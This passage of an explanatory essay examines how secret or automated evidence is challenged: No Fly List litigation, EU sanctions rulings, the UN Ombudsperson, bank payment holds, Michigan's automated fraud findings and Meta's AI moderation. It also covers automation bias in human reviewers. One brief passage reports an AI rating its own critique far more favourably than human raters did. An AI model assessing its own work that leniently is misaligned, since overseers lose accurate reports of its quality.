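Some cases would remain unclear, so the audit needs a separate category for them. HMRC has been testing or reviewing other data, such as border entry records and credit reference files, but has not yet found a source that reliably improves its judgement of where people live. Suppose an auditor checks 400 claims that HMRC ended because nobody replied, and finds that 280 of the families had left the UK, 60 still lived there and qualified, and 60 could not be traced. HMRC was wrong in 15 per cent of these cases if all the untraceable families were ineligible, and in 30 per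 cent if they were all eligible. An auditor who reports only one of these figures is placing the burden of proof on either the families or HMRC.

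## What to do when the evidence is secret

An auditor who doubts a Child Benefit decision can explain the doubt to the family and ask for bank statements. A security agency often can't be that open. Suppose an informant reports that a man offered money to a bomb-maker at a dinner for four. If the agency tells the man this, he can work out who the informant is, and the informant may be in danger. If it mentions only "concerns about your associations", he has no reason to mention that he was in hospital that night.

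Agencies also depend on foreign governments, which may stop sharing intelligence if it turns up in court. A real plotter who learns what the agency knows can change phones, move money and warn others. Restricted parties reply that nobody has tested the evidence. An informant may have confused the accused with another man of the same name, or may want revenge, and often only the accused can show this.

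Untested evidence is also weaker. Suppose an agency lists 100 people, each on one informant's report, and half of the reports are true. If the agency showed everyone the details, 30 of the 50 falsely accused people could disprove them. Of the 70 people left, 50 would be guilty, so the agency could be 71 per cent sure about each of them. If it kept the details secret, it could be only 50 per cent sure about each of the 100.

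### The No Fly List

The US government's terrorist watchlist contains more than one million people, including about 6,000 Americans. These figures come from a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, cited in Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The FBI runs the Threat Screening Center, which decides who goes on the list. The test is "reasonable suspicion that the individual is a known or suspected terrorist", according to *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche*, a 2026 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. People on the watchlist may face extra searches at airports and borders.

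The No Fly List is a smaller list within it, and the people listed may not board a US airline's flights or any flight through US airspace. To add someone, the Center must also find that the person poses one of four threats: terrorism against an aircraft, domestic terrorism against the homeland, international terrorism against US government facilities abroad, or a violent act of terrorism that the person is operationally capable of carrying out.

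The government can search a suspect thoroughly and then let them fly, so only the much smaller risk that remains after a search can justify a ban. Without that option, the decision formula would support a low standard. If letting an attacker board does 10,000 times as much harm as wrongly barring a traveller, the threshold would be about 1 in 10,000, and nearly everyone on the list could be harmless. But the courts have accepted the government's argument that no alternative to a ban is completely effective.

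Until 2015, the government would neither confirm nor deny that a traveller was on the No Fly List. The Congressional Research Service's *The No Fly List* (2014) describes this policy and a redress process that gave travellers no chance to contest a listing. An appeals court could review the case afterwards, but it read the government's evidence in private, without the traveller. The secrecy was meant to stop a terrorist group from sending ten members through the redress process to learn which of them the FBI knew about, though the group could have learned much the same by buying them plane tickets and seeing who was refused boarding.

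In June 2014, Judge Anna Brown held in *Latif v. Holder* that the procedure for challenging No-Fly List determinations violated due process (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, *Opinion and Order*, 2014). She considered the three *Mathews* factors and saw a high risk of mistakes because the standard was low and the file contained only the government's side. She suggested that the government could give travellers an unclassified summary of its reasons, or show the secret evidence to lawyers with a security clearance. *Court Demands New Procedures for Challenging No-Fly List Determinations* (Danzer, 2014) summarizes the opinion.

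Since 2015, the government has told US citizens and permanent residents who ask for redress whether they are on the No Fly List. They can then request the reasons, with an unclassified summary of the supporting information, and send a reply. If the Center still wants to keep the listing, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) makes the final decision. In *Faisal Nabin Kashem v. William Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected a due process challenge to this procedure.

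#### What a summary can leave out

The new procedure puts the first burden of production on whoever imposed the restriction, but very little information can satisfy it. Saad bin Khalid, an American citizen, could not board a flight from Pakistan to the United States in 2019. In January 2022 the government wrote to him that it was concerned about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and about his candour in an FBI interview in 2012, when he was 16 or 17. The letter did not name the organisation, according to the extracts in an April 2026 ruling (*Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, FindLaw). Khalid replied that he had told the truth as he remembered it and had no association with foreign terrorists. His lawyers guessed that the evidence came from his estranged mother and called her unreliable.

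The TSA kept him on the list, and the court upheld the decision after reading the secret part of the file without him. The judges said courts should rely on such evidence only in extraordinary cases, after the government has disclosed as much as it safely can, and they were satisfied that it had done so here.

The standard of proof was low enough that no one at any stage had to decide whether Khalid was probably dangerous. The Center needed only reasonable suspicion. The TSA's findings closely followed the Center's, and the court thought it reasonable for the TSA to trust the body that holds the intelligence. The court itself asked only whether a reasonable person might accept the evidence as adequate, and it gives the government extra deference on national security.

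A more specific summary can change the result. In another case mentioned in the same ruling, the government told a traveller named Tarhuni that it had concerns about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He described in detail what he had done there, and the government took him off the list, partly because of his submission. Tarhuni knew which country and years to write about, while Khalid's summary referred to an interview from ten years earlier and an unnamed organisation.

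Khalid also tried to contest his place on the wider watchlist. A lower court normally hears watchlist claims, but removing Khalid from the watchlist would automatically remove him from the No Fly List, and only the appeals court may set aside the TSA's order. The D.C. Circuit therefore held, with one judge dissenting, that the lower court could not hear his claim. The appeals court can review the TSA's orders but cannot give orders to the Center, which controls the watchlist and supplied the evidence for his No Fly listing.

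### The wrong box and the unanswered lawsuit

Some mistakes have nothing to do with what the restricted party did. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to fly from San Francisco to Hawaii on 2 January 2005, and police led her away in handcuffs. According to the trial court's findings in *Ibrahim II* (2014), she was allowed to fly the next day, but the government revoked her student visa while she was in Malaysia.

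An FBI agent filled in a form about Ibrahim incorrectly. It asked agents to tick the databases in which a person should *not* appear, and he did the opposite, according to a Just Security article by one of her expert witnesses. She took nine years to clear her name, according to The Nation's *After an FBI Agent Checked the Wrong Box, a Woman Was Barred*. A court opinion reproduced in a Justice Department filing describes "stubborn opposition at every turn" to her requests for evidence. The government eventually conceded that she had never been a threat to national security.

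Ibrahim could not have found this error by describing her life to the FBI, however honestly. But anyone who had to write down the reasons for her listing would probably have discovered that the agent never meant to ban her. A duty to write down reasons can therefore help even if the restricted party never sees them. It would help much less if the file contained a plausible but false report. The expert witness says courts will find it harder to decide how much protection people need when the error is less blatant.

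Sometimes the government avoids justifying a listing by removing the person from the list. It took Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, off the No Fly List in 2016 while he was suing over it, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. It promised not to relist him on the basis of "currently available information". In March 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, as Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) summarises.

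*Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) explains that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct and wants the case dismissed has a "formidable burden" to show that the conduct won't recur. Without that burden, the government could take Fikre off the no-fly list and put him back on as soon as the court closed the case. The government promised not to relist him for what he had already done, but did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again. If he had been banned for attending a particular mosque, for example, he still could not know whether going back would put him on the list again.

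In Yonas Fikre's No Fly List case, the government warned that letting such suits continue could force it to disclose classified information, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. The ACLU's brief, *Federal Bureau of Investigation et al v Yonas Fikre* (2023), replied that national security did not justify shifting the burden to the person suing. The Court sided with Fikre, but its ruling was narrow because the government had to prove only that the dispute was over, not that it had been right to list him. Justice Gorsuch called the judgment provisional because the government could still meet that burden later.

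#### A wider list with less oversight

In March 2025, two months after the Oversight Board's report, the Terrorist Screening Center changed its name to the Threat Screening Center to reflect a mission that now includes organised crime. In a statement that Punjab Outlook reposted as *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*, the FBI said that the government had designated eight drug cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations, and that the Center could significantly increase its information on such groups. That may produce more cases in which the evidence against someone is a link to a gang member, who may also be their cousin or neighbour.

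Meanwhile, the government removed all but one of the Board's members in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Civil liberties groups questioned an April 2026 report in which the Board's staff praised Section 702 surveillance. GAO, Congress's auditor, still examines the watchlist, and reported in August 2025 on how it treats US persons. But the watchlist itself holds names, birth dates, fingerprints and similar details, so an inspector judging whether someone belongs on it also needs the intelligence behind the entry.

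### Europe puts the burden on the authority

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, takes a different approach to secret evidence. In October 2001 a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi resident, as an associate of Osama bin Laden's network, and the EU froze his funds. The court upheld the annulment of the freeze in July 2013, in a judgment usually called Kadi II.

The EU authority must give the listed person at least the UN committee's summary of reasons, consider the person's reply and examine whether the reasons are well founded, according to Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013). If the person goes to court, the authority must substantiate the reasons, and the person does not have to disprove them. ICCT's *Setting the Record Straight* (2013), a commentary from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, calls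 this "reversing the burden of proof back to normal".

The Court separated the duty to give reasons from the duty to prove them. One allegation was that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The Court found this too vague because it gave no dates and did not name the firms or the extremists. The journal article *Commission v. Kadi* notes that the other reasons were mostly detailed enough for him to answer, but that the authorities produced no evidence for them once he denied them. A single sufficiently serious reason would have been enough to keep the freeze if the authorities had substantiated it.

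An EU authority can still keep evidence from the listed person if disclosure would endanger security, but the court must see the evidence and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it is, the court can look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary, and must consider how much less weight the evidence deserves because the person could not answer it, as in the example of the 100 informants' reports.

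The Court soon applied this rule to the EU's Council, which had frozen the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian company, for alleged involvement in Iran's nuclear programme. The Council refused on security grounds to provide anything beyond its statement of reasons. In November 2013 the Court ruled that the Council had not proved its case, because it had produced no evidence, not even a summary of the secret material, according to CEJE (2013), a centre for European legal studies in Geneva. In Khalid's case, by contrast, the American government gave the judges its secret file, and they accepted it.

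The obvious objection to the European rule is that a dangerous party may escape restriction because an intelligence service won't share what it knows, even with judges. The Council often gets its information from member states and cannot force them to release it. But the rule gives those states a reason to share at least a summary, since otherwise they lose the restriction. The Council can also list someone again for new reasons after losing a case, which lets it restore a well-founded restriction but means that a party who wins may get only brief relief.

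#### Passenger data and human review

EU countries collect booking data on air passengers, and software compares it with police databases and with criteria meant to identify likely terrorists and serious criminals. In 2022, in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group (C-817/19), the Court of Justice upheld this system but limited it. A person must review each automated match individually before the passenger data unit passes it to the police.

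The Court had good reason to insist on human review. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false positives. The review happens before any restriction and needs no help from the passenger, so the evidence can stay secret. It works well for mistaken identity but cannot test an accusation that looks as convincing to the reviewer as it did to the software.

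The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. It feared that nobody could explain why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make the match hard to review or to challenge in court. Authorities don't have to reveal the exact criteria during their own procedure, but passengers must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the passenger can normally examine the criteria and the evidence, but if state security is at risk, only the judges may see them.

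### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN took Kadi off its list in October 2012, before he won in Luxembourg, through a different procedure. People on the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list can apply to an Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council created in 2009. The Ombudsperson spends several months collecting information from governments, questions the listed person and reports to the sanctions committee, whose members are the 15 countries on the Council. The test is whether the information available *today* provides a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. Even someone who supported Al-Qaida can therefore come off the list after breaking with it.

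Since 2011, a recommendation to delist has taken effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all 15 members agree to keep the listing. A member that disagrees with the recommendation can also refer the case to the full Security Council. Before 2011, delisting needed every member's agreement, so a single government could block it without giving a reason. Suppose each member is independently 90 per cent likely to favour keeping a particular name. The person had practically no chance of coming off the list under the old rule, but has about a 79 per cent chance under the new one if no member refers the case, because the chance that all 15 agree to keep the name is 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 21 per cent.

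In the office's first decade, roughly seven in ten completed petitions ended in delisting, and the committee never overruled a recommendation to delist. As with appeals against platforms, the success rate is not an error rate, because some of the successful petitioners had been listed correctly years before. But the record shows that governments accepted the results even though each had given up its veto.

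The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to hand over intelligence. Some governments have agreed to share classified material, while others decide case by case. A government that shares nothing makes a recommendation to delist more likely, so the rule gives governments much the same incentive to disclose as the Fulmen judgment. The listed person still may not see everything, and has to trust the Ombudsperson to ask the right questions. The procedure also depends on one official. After the second Ombudsperson left in August 2017, the post was vacant for almost a year, and petitioners had to wait. People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the procedure.

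### Banks that may not explain

Bank customers can face similar secrecy without any suspicion of terrorism. In the UK, a bank can commit an offence by moving money it suspects comes from crime. It can protect itself by sending a suspicious-activity report to the National Crime Agency and asking for consent to make the payment. Telling the customer about the report can be a crime ("tipping off"). So a British customer may hear only that the payment is delayed, whereas the architecture firm in Kochi at least learned which police force was behind its frozen accounts.

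The law limits the secrecy with deadlines.

| Stage | Time limit | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The agency considers the bank's request | Seven working days | The bank may make the payment |
| The agency refuses, and a moratorium begins | 31 days | The bank may make the payment |
| A judge extends the moratorium | Up to 31 days at a time, and at most 186 more days in total | The bank may make the payment |

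Investigators who want to hold the money for longer need a different court order, such as one that freezes it. This default is better for the customer than most in the earlier sections, because the legal bar ends if the authorities don't respond, even if the customer never knew about it. But a bank that is still suspicious can refuse to make the payment and close the account, and the customer may never find out why.

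Until 2017 the moratorium could not be extended. Now a judge can extend it if the investigators are working diligently and quickly, they need more time, and giving them more time is reasonable. The judge does not have to find that the money probably came from crime. The judge can also exclude the customer from part of the hearing and withhold information. With all possible extensions, a hold can last 217 days after the agency's refusal, and a small business might fail long before then.

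A customer can sue the bank afterwards, but the bank has little to prove. Jayesh Shah and his wife said that HSBC's delays to four payments in 2006 and 2007 had cost them more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank would have to prove at trial that it had really suspected money laundering. The bank did so in 2012 and won. In English law, suspecting something means thinking there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true, so the bank had the burden of persuasion but a very low standard to meet. It also had to prove only what its own staff had thought, not that the Shahs had done anything wrong.

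The case for secrecy is stronger in the first week than in the seventh month. At first, the customer may think the payment has a technical problem, and investigators can trace the rest of the money. After several months, a guilty customer has almost certainly guessed what happened, while an innocent one still doesn't know which payment to explain. A judge who grants a third or fourth extension could therefore require investigators to name the payment, unless they can show what harm that would still do.

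### Summaries, cleared lawyers and inspectors

Where full disclosure is too dangerous, there are three common ways to test part of the evidence.

| Remedy | What it does best | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Lets the restricted party rebut a specific false claim | Whether the secret part of the file supports the summary |
| Security-cleared advocate | Lets a lawyer attack weak or contradictory evidence | Facts that only the restricted party knows |
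| Independent inspection | Finds clerical errors, old evidence and patterns across many files | Whether a plausible report about one person is true |

In some immigration and national security cases, Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to read the secret evidence and argue for the restricted party in closed hearings. Once they have read the evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. A special advocate could have noticed the mistake on Ibrahim's form. But an advocate who read about the dinner for four would not know that the client was in hospital, and could not ask. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, recognised this problem in 2009 when it ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which could confine them to their homes for much of the day, must learn enough about the allegations to give their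 advocates effective instructions.

The remedies work best together because they catch different mistakes. Suppose 100 people are wrongly on a list, 40 because of paperwork errors and 60 because of false reports. An inspector who finds 90 per cent of the paperwork errors but only 10 per cent of the false reports clears 36 + 6 = 42 people. If a detailed summary allows 25 per cent of the people listed through paperwork errors and 60 per cent of those falsely reported to clear themselves, 10 + 36 = 46 people get off the list. Using both methods clears about 75 people if they work independently. But if the summaries are as vague as Khalid's and only 10 per cent of the falsely reported can answer them, just 16 people can clear themselves using summaries alone.

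About 25 people would remain on the list even with both remedies, and what happens to them depends on who bears the burden of proof. The European courts would lift a restriction if the authority can't substantiate it, while the American courts would probably leave it in place if the secret file looks reasonable. The best rule may depend on how severe the restriction is. An extra search at the airport delays the traveller by an hour, so the harm, H, is small and an untested report may be enough to justify it. A flight ban that has lasted seven years does far more harm, so the government should have to either give the traveller at least one allegation specific enough to answer or replace the ban with the extra search.

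## Whether review corrects mistakes

The TSA may have kept Saad bin Khalid on the No Fly List because the listing was right, or because it trusted the Threat Screening Center too readily. Unless restrictions expire automatically, every rule for lifting them depends on a review, and the same doubt applies whenever a reviewer upholds a restriction. The reviewer can be the system that imposed the restriction, a different AI, a person who can see that the system flagged the case, or a person who cannot.

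### Software that checks software

The Oversight Board's objection to automated rechecks is strongest for simple detectors, because a simple detector that misclassifies a family photo will usually make the same mistake on appeal.

A language model may give a different answer on a second run, but it may also be lenient about its own work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which an AI rated its own critique of a research paper 8 and found no faults. Four people rated the same critique 5, 5, 5 and 6. This was a single critique, so it only illustrates the risk.

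A different AI may avoid the first one's errors but make its own. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that assessed reviewers' comments on scientific papers, several in the same conversation. Once it suspected that a reviewer had read the wrong paper, it applied nearly the same reasoning to everything else that reviewer had written. If an AI checks a user's ten strikes in one session, it could similarly decide all ten based on an early conclusion that the user is a spammer. Assessing each strike in a fresh session would reduce this risk with little extra work. Little published evidence exists on how often a second AI catches wrongful suspensions.

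### People who can see the flag

Laws require human review on the assumption that a person will notice what the software missed. But people can rely too heavily on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened job candidates with a simulated AI that favoured certain races. Their choices showed little bias without the AI's suggestions, according to the University of Washington (2025), but they followed a severely biased AI about 90 per cent of the time.

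Professional experience does not always help reviewers correct an AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed the AI's advice in only 55 per cent of cases, but they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Similarly, a moderator who overturns many suspensions may be overturning the wrong ones.

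Other experiments found much less bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, while right advice led them to correct a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7 per cent understates the risk to someone wrongly flagged, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft, and both groups also showed rates of bias below 10 per cent.

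*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the choice of participants may explain much of the difference. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who had no stake in the answers and a reason to finish quickly. A moderator with hundreds of cases a day may know the rules well but also have a reason to hurry.

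The design of the reviewer's screen can also affect whether mistakes are corrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its errors when correcting them took extra effort. If a moderator can uphold a ban with one click but must write a paragraph to lift it, the user has a heavier burden of proof than the official rule suggests. The platform could require a written reason for either decision.

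Experiments may also fail to detect habits that form slowly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) considers reviewers who agree with an algorithm more the longer they use it. An experiment that shows these reviewers the algorithm's advice on a random selection of cases can underestimate the effect of showing it on every case, as a real review queue does.

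### People who cannot see the flag

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) compared human reviews of the same 60 AI-generated video ads with an AI's findings shown and hidden. People marked defects at a rate 31 percentage points lower (95 per cent interval 24 to 39) when the findings were hidden. They probably missed some real defects, because a blind reviewer also marked far fewer of the defects on which most of the original reviewers agreed. However, the original reviewers had seen the AI's findings. Only two people did the blind reviews, and one of them had reviewed ads in the original round.

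Hiding the system's flag from moderators may free more innocent users but also let more violations through. It is hard to do properly, because a moderator whose queue contains only suspended accounts knows that the system flagged all of them. The platform would have to mix in ordinary accounts, and adding one for every suspended account would double the number of accounts to review.

The pathology experiment suggests a compromise. A moderator could record a judgement before seeing the flag, then decide whether to change it. The moderator can still use what the system found, and the platform can measure how often moderators change a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the flag.

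### Michigan's fraud findings

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) describes what happened when people joined the process run by MIDAS, the state's automated benefits system. It covers 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
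|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial count. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency had by then reviewed 22,427 findings and confirmed 1,462 as fraud. In most of the cases that the full review reversed, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

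The table does not show how much the investigators helped. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, so fraud may have been more common in their cases from the start. Anyone they cleared received no penalty and is therefore missing from the table. If 85 of every 100 accusations they received were wrong, and they never cleared a real fraudster, they would have had to clear 73 of those 85 people to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44 per cent. But if only 44 of every 100 accusations were wrong, they could have reached the same share by approving all of them.

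The agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent, although none of the people concerned had appealed. A rule that reopens cases only when someone objects would have left all of these findings in place.

Claimants sued in 2015 over the seizure of wages, tax refunds and other assets, and the State of Michigan (2022) announced a settlement seven years later. A court approved it in January 2024, giving $20 million to about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The claimants' lawyers had found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. By the time of the settlement, many claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

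Systems that rely mainly on staff can also do badly. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, cite federal figures showing that nearly half of American food-aid denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice. They argue that due process requires agencies to measure whether people or software make more mistakes, and they point to the Internal Revenue Service's evaluation of its partly automated phone help line as evidence that this is feasible.

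### Meta's AI reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its moderation in the next few years, while people would keep a "key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, writes that Meta was giving AI more power over appeals too, and later laid off people who did that work. These accounts could both be accurate if people decide only some appeals. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90 per cent in some categories by the end of the year.

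In July The New York Times reported on five banned accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta's staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

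Meta replied that its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. It also said its older tools had banned all five accounts. If so, the bans are not evidence against the new tools. But Hanson's failed appeal and Rodney's long search for help still raise doubts about how Meta corrects mistakes, whichever tool makes them.

In November Meta qualified the claim, saying the figures were averages from its latest tests and applied "when enforcing against violating content" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees had told The Guardian that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed.

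An improvement of this size is plausible. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91 per cent of removals on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a figure of 87 per cent for Instagram. If human reviewers make 910 correct removals and 90 wrong ones, tools that match Meta's claim would make about 1,001 correct removals and 78 wrong ones, so 93 per cent would be correct. But the published figures cover content and do not separate decisions by AI from decisions by people.

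An average can also hide worse treatment of account holders. Suppose human reviewers make 950 mistakes about posts and 50 wrongful bans, while the AI makes 780 mistakes about posts and 90 wrongful bans. The AI makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall but almost twice as many wrongful bans. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reflects the general point by estimating mistakes separately for each type of violation before adding them up.

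Even if the AI makes better first decisions, letting it decide appeals too could leave more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose every wrongly banned user appeals. If human staff wrongly ban 1,000 users and human reviewers restore 60 per cent, 400 stay banned. If the AI wrongly bans 870 users and restores 30 per cent on appeal, 609 stay banned. It would have to restore about 54 per cent to match the human result. If the AI made the bans and human reviewers still restored 60 per cent, 348 users would stay banned.

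To test its claim, Meta would need to have the AI and human staff separately decide the same random sample of cases, and have a blind panel determine the right answers. It should report wrong removals separately from missed violations, and bans separately from posts, for each language and type of violation. For appeals, the most useful figure would be the share of wrongful bans that each kind of reviewer reverses.

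Meta should also report failures that occur outside its tests. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. A person may also make mistakes, but a software fault can affect millions of decisions at once.

Meta can provide quick human review when it has a strong reason to. In October, after Brazil's electoral court threatened Meta with daily fines, the company told the court that a person would check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Reviewing every suspended user's case that quickly would cost far more, but Meta could offer it first to those who stand to lose most.

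### What a renewal rate can show

Renewing a restriction should include reviewing it, but those who impose restrictions rarely publish how many they end at renewal. Michigan's review is a useful but imperfect comparison. The agency reopened cases without waiting for an appeal, but it did so only once, under new leadership and heavy political pressure.

Good review can produce a high renewal rate, so a high rate does not prove that reviewers approve everything. Suppose a platform restricts 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. Every month a reviewer lifts 70 per cent of the remaining wrongful restrictions and none of the justified ones. The renewal rate would be 86 per cent in the first month and about 95 per cent in the second.

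| Month | Restrictions reviewed | Wrongful ones among them | Ended | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 86% |
| 2 | 860 | 60 | 42 | 95% |
| 3 | 818 | 18 | 13 | 98% |

The renewal rate rises because the review is working, but neither a high rate nor a low one is proof of careful review. A reviewer who lifted 2 per cent of restrictions at random, without opening a file, would also have a renewal rate of 98 per cent in the third month, and one who lifted half at random would have a rate of 50 per cent.

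Comparing how often reviewers renew restrictions in strong and weak cases is more informative. For example, if the evidence weakens while a partial restriction is in force, reviewers should end more of the old restrictions on accounts that have shown no further sign of abuse. If they renew these as often as recent restrictions with fresh complaints, they are probably not looking at the evidence.

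### Measuring the reviewers

A platform can measure its reviewers directly by adding test cases with known answers to their queue. Suppose it plants 100 wrongful suspensions and 100 justified ones, and a reviewer lifts 70 of the wrongful ones and 2 of the justified ones. The same reviewer lifts 6 per cent of real suspensions. If e is the share of real suspensions that are wrongful, then

0.70e + 0.02(1 − e) = 0.06

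e = 0.04/0.68, or about 6 per cent.

The reviewer's renewal rate of 94 per cent is therefore reasonable. Someone who lifted 6 per cent of all cases at random would have the same renewal rate but catch only about 6 of the 100 planted mistakes. The test cases must look like real ones and be as hard, or the test will overstate the reviewer's accuracy. Accounts later found to have been hijacked, with the later evidence removed, would be a good source.

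Another method is to give the same case to two reviewers who cannot see each other's decisions. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees separately judged 882 papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If appeals against bans were equally inconsistent, the result would depend heavily on which reviewer got the case. But agreement does not prove accuracy, because two reviewers who both see the system's flag may make the same mistake. Meta says in *Precision* (2025) that it may have two people check a sampled removal and a third settle disagreements.

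Random quality audits can find problems in groups that test cases miss. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a platform where AI labels help train the moderation system. The platform checks automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones and corrects labels after successful appeals. The AI wrongly flagged 13.2 per cent of harmless videos in the language group where it performed worst, compared with 8.6 per cent overall.

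An audit also needs reliable answers to compare decisions with. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked software that labels job adverts as remote work. Two people read 650 adverts, including ones the software had not flagged, without seeing the salaries that the labels would later help to explain. They found that the employers' "remote" field was often wrong where it disagreed with the software, so an audit based on that field would have attributed the employers' errors to the software. Appeal results would also be a poor standard for auditing moderators, because they leave out mistakes that nobody contests.

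## What lifting too early and too late costs

Even a careful reviewer will be unsure about some cases, and the right decision then depends on whether lifting a warranted restriction (L in the decision formula) would do more harm than keeping an unwarranted one (H). Both harms depend on time. A money mule can empty a released account within hours, while a freeze hurts an innocent shopkeeper more as each bill falls due.

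### How fast stolen money leaves an account

In *Following the Fraud*, Westmore and Owen (2025) studied £7.2 million that left the accounts of known money mules at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. Of the money that came into these accounts, nearly 28 per cent left within 15 minutes and another 25 per cent within an hour. Less than 15 per cent was still there after a day. Lloyds funded the research, and the pattern may differ at other banks.

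At that speed, a bank that wrongly releases £10,000 to a mule loses about £5,300 if it notices after an hour, and more than £8,500 if it notices after a day. A mule who has just got an account back may move the money even faster.

The same figures weaken the case for holds that start late. Thai victims take about 20 hours on average to realise what has happened and report it, according to a central bank official quoted in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). A bank that acts a day after a £10,000 theft can save at most about £1,500 in the first account. If a wrongful freeze costs an innocent customer £300, the threshold for freezing rises from 3 per cent (300/(300 + 10,000)) just after the theft to 17 per cent (300/(300 + 1,500)) a day later. The threshold would be lower if the account was likely to receive more stolen money.

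The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* explains that the bureau sends the details of suitable cases to the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. The cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026) reports that the FBI handled 3,900 such incidents in 2025, involving $1.16 billion, and got $679 million frozen. That is 58 per cent of the money, but mostly in cases that reached the FBI while there was still something to freeze. Online fraud cost American victims more than $17.7 billion that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and the frozen money equals about 4 per cent of that. In the UK, scams that trick people into sending a payment themselves cost over £450 million in 2024.

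In a survey described in PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank*, 53 per cent of victims who told their bank recovered most or all of their money, compared with 12 per cent of those who told nobody. Part of the gap may come from banks refunding customers out of their own funds, and people may be more likely to report a scam when they expect a refund. The survey therefore can't show how much money a faster hold would save.

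### Whether suspended users offend again

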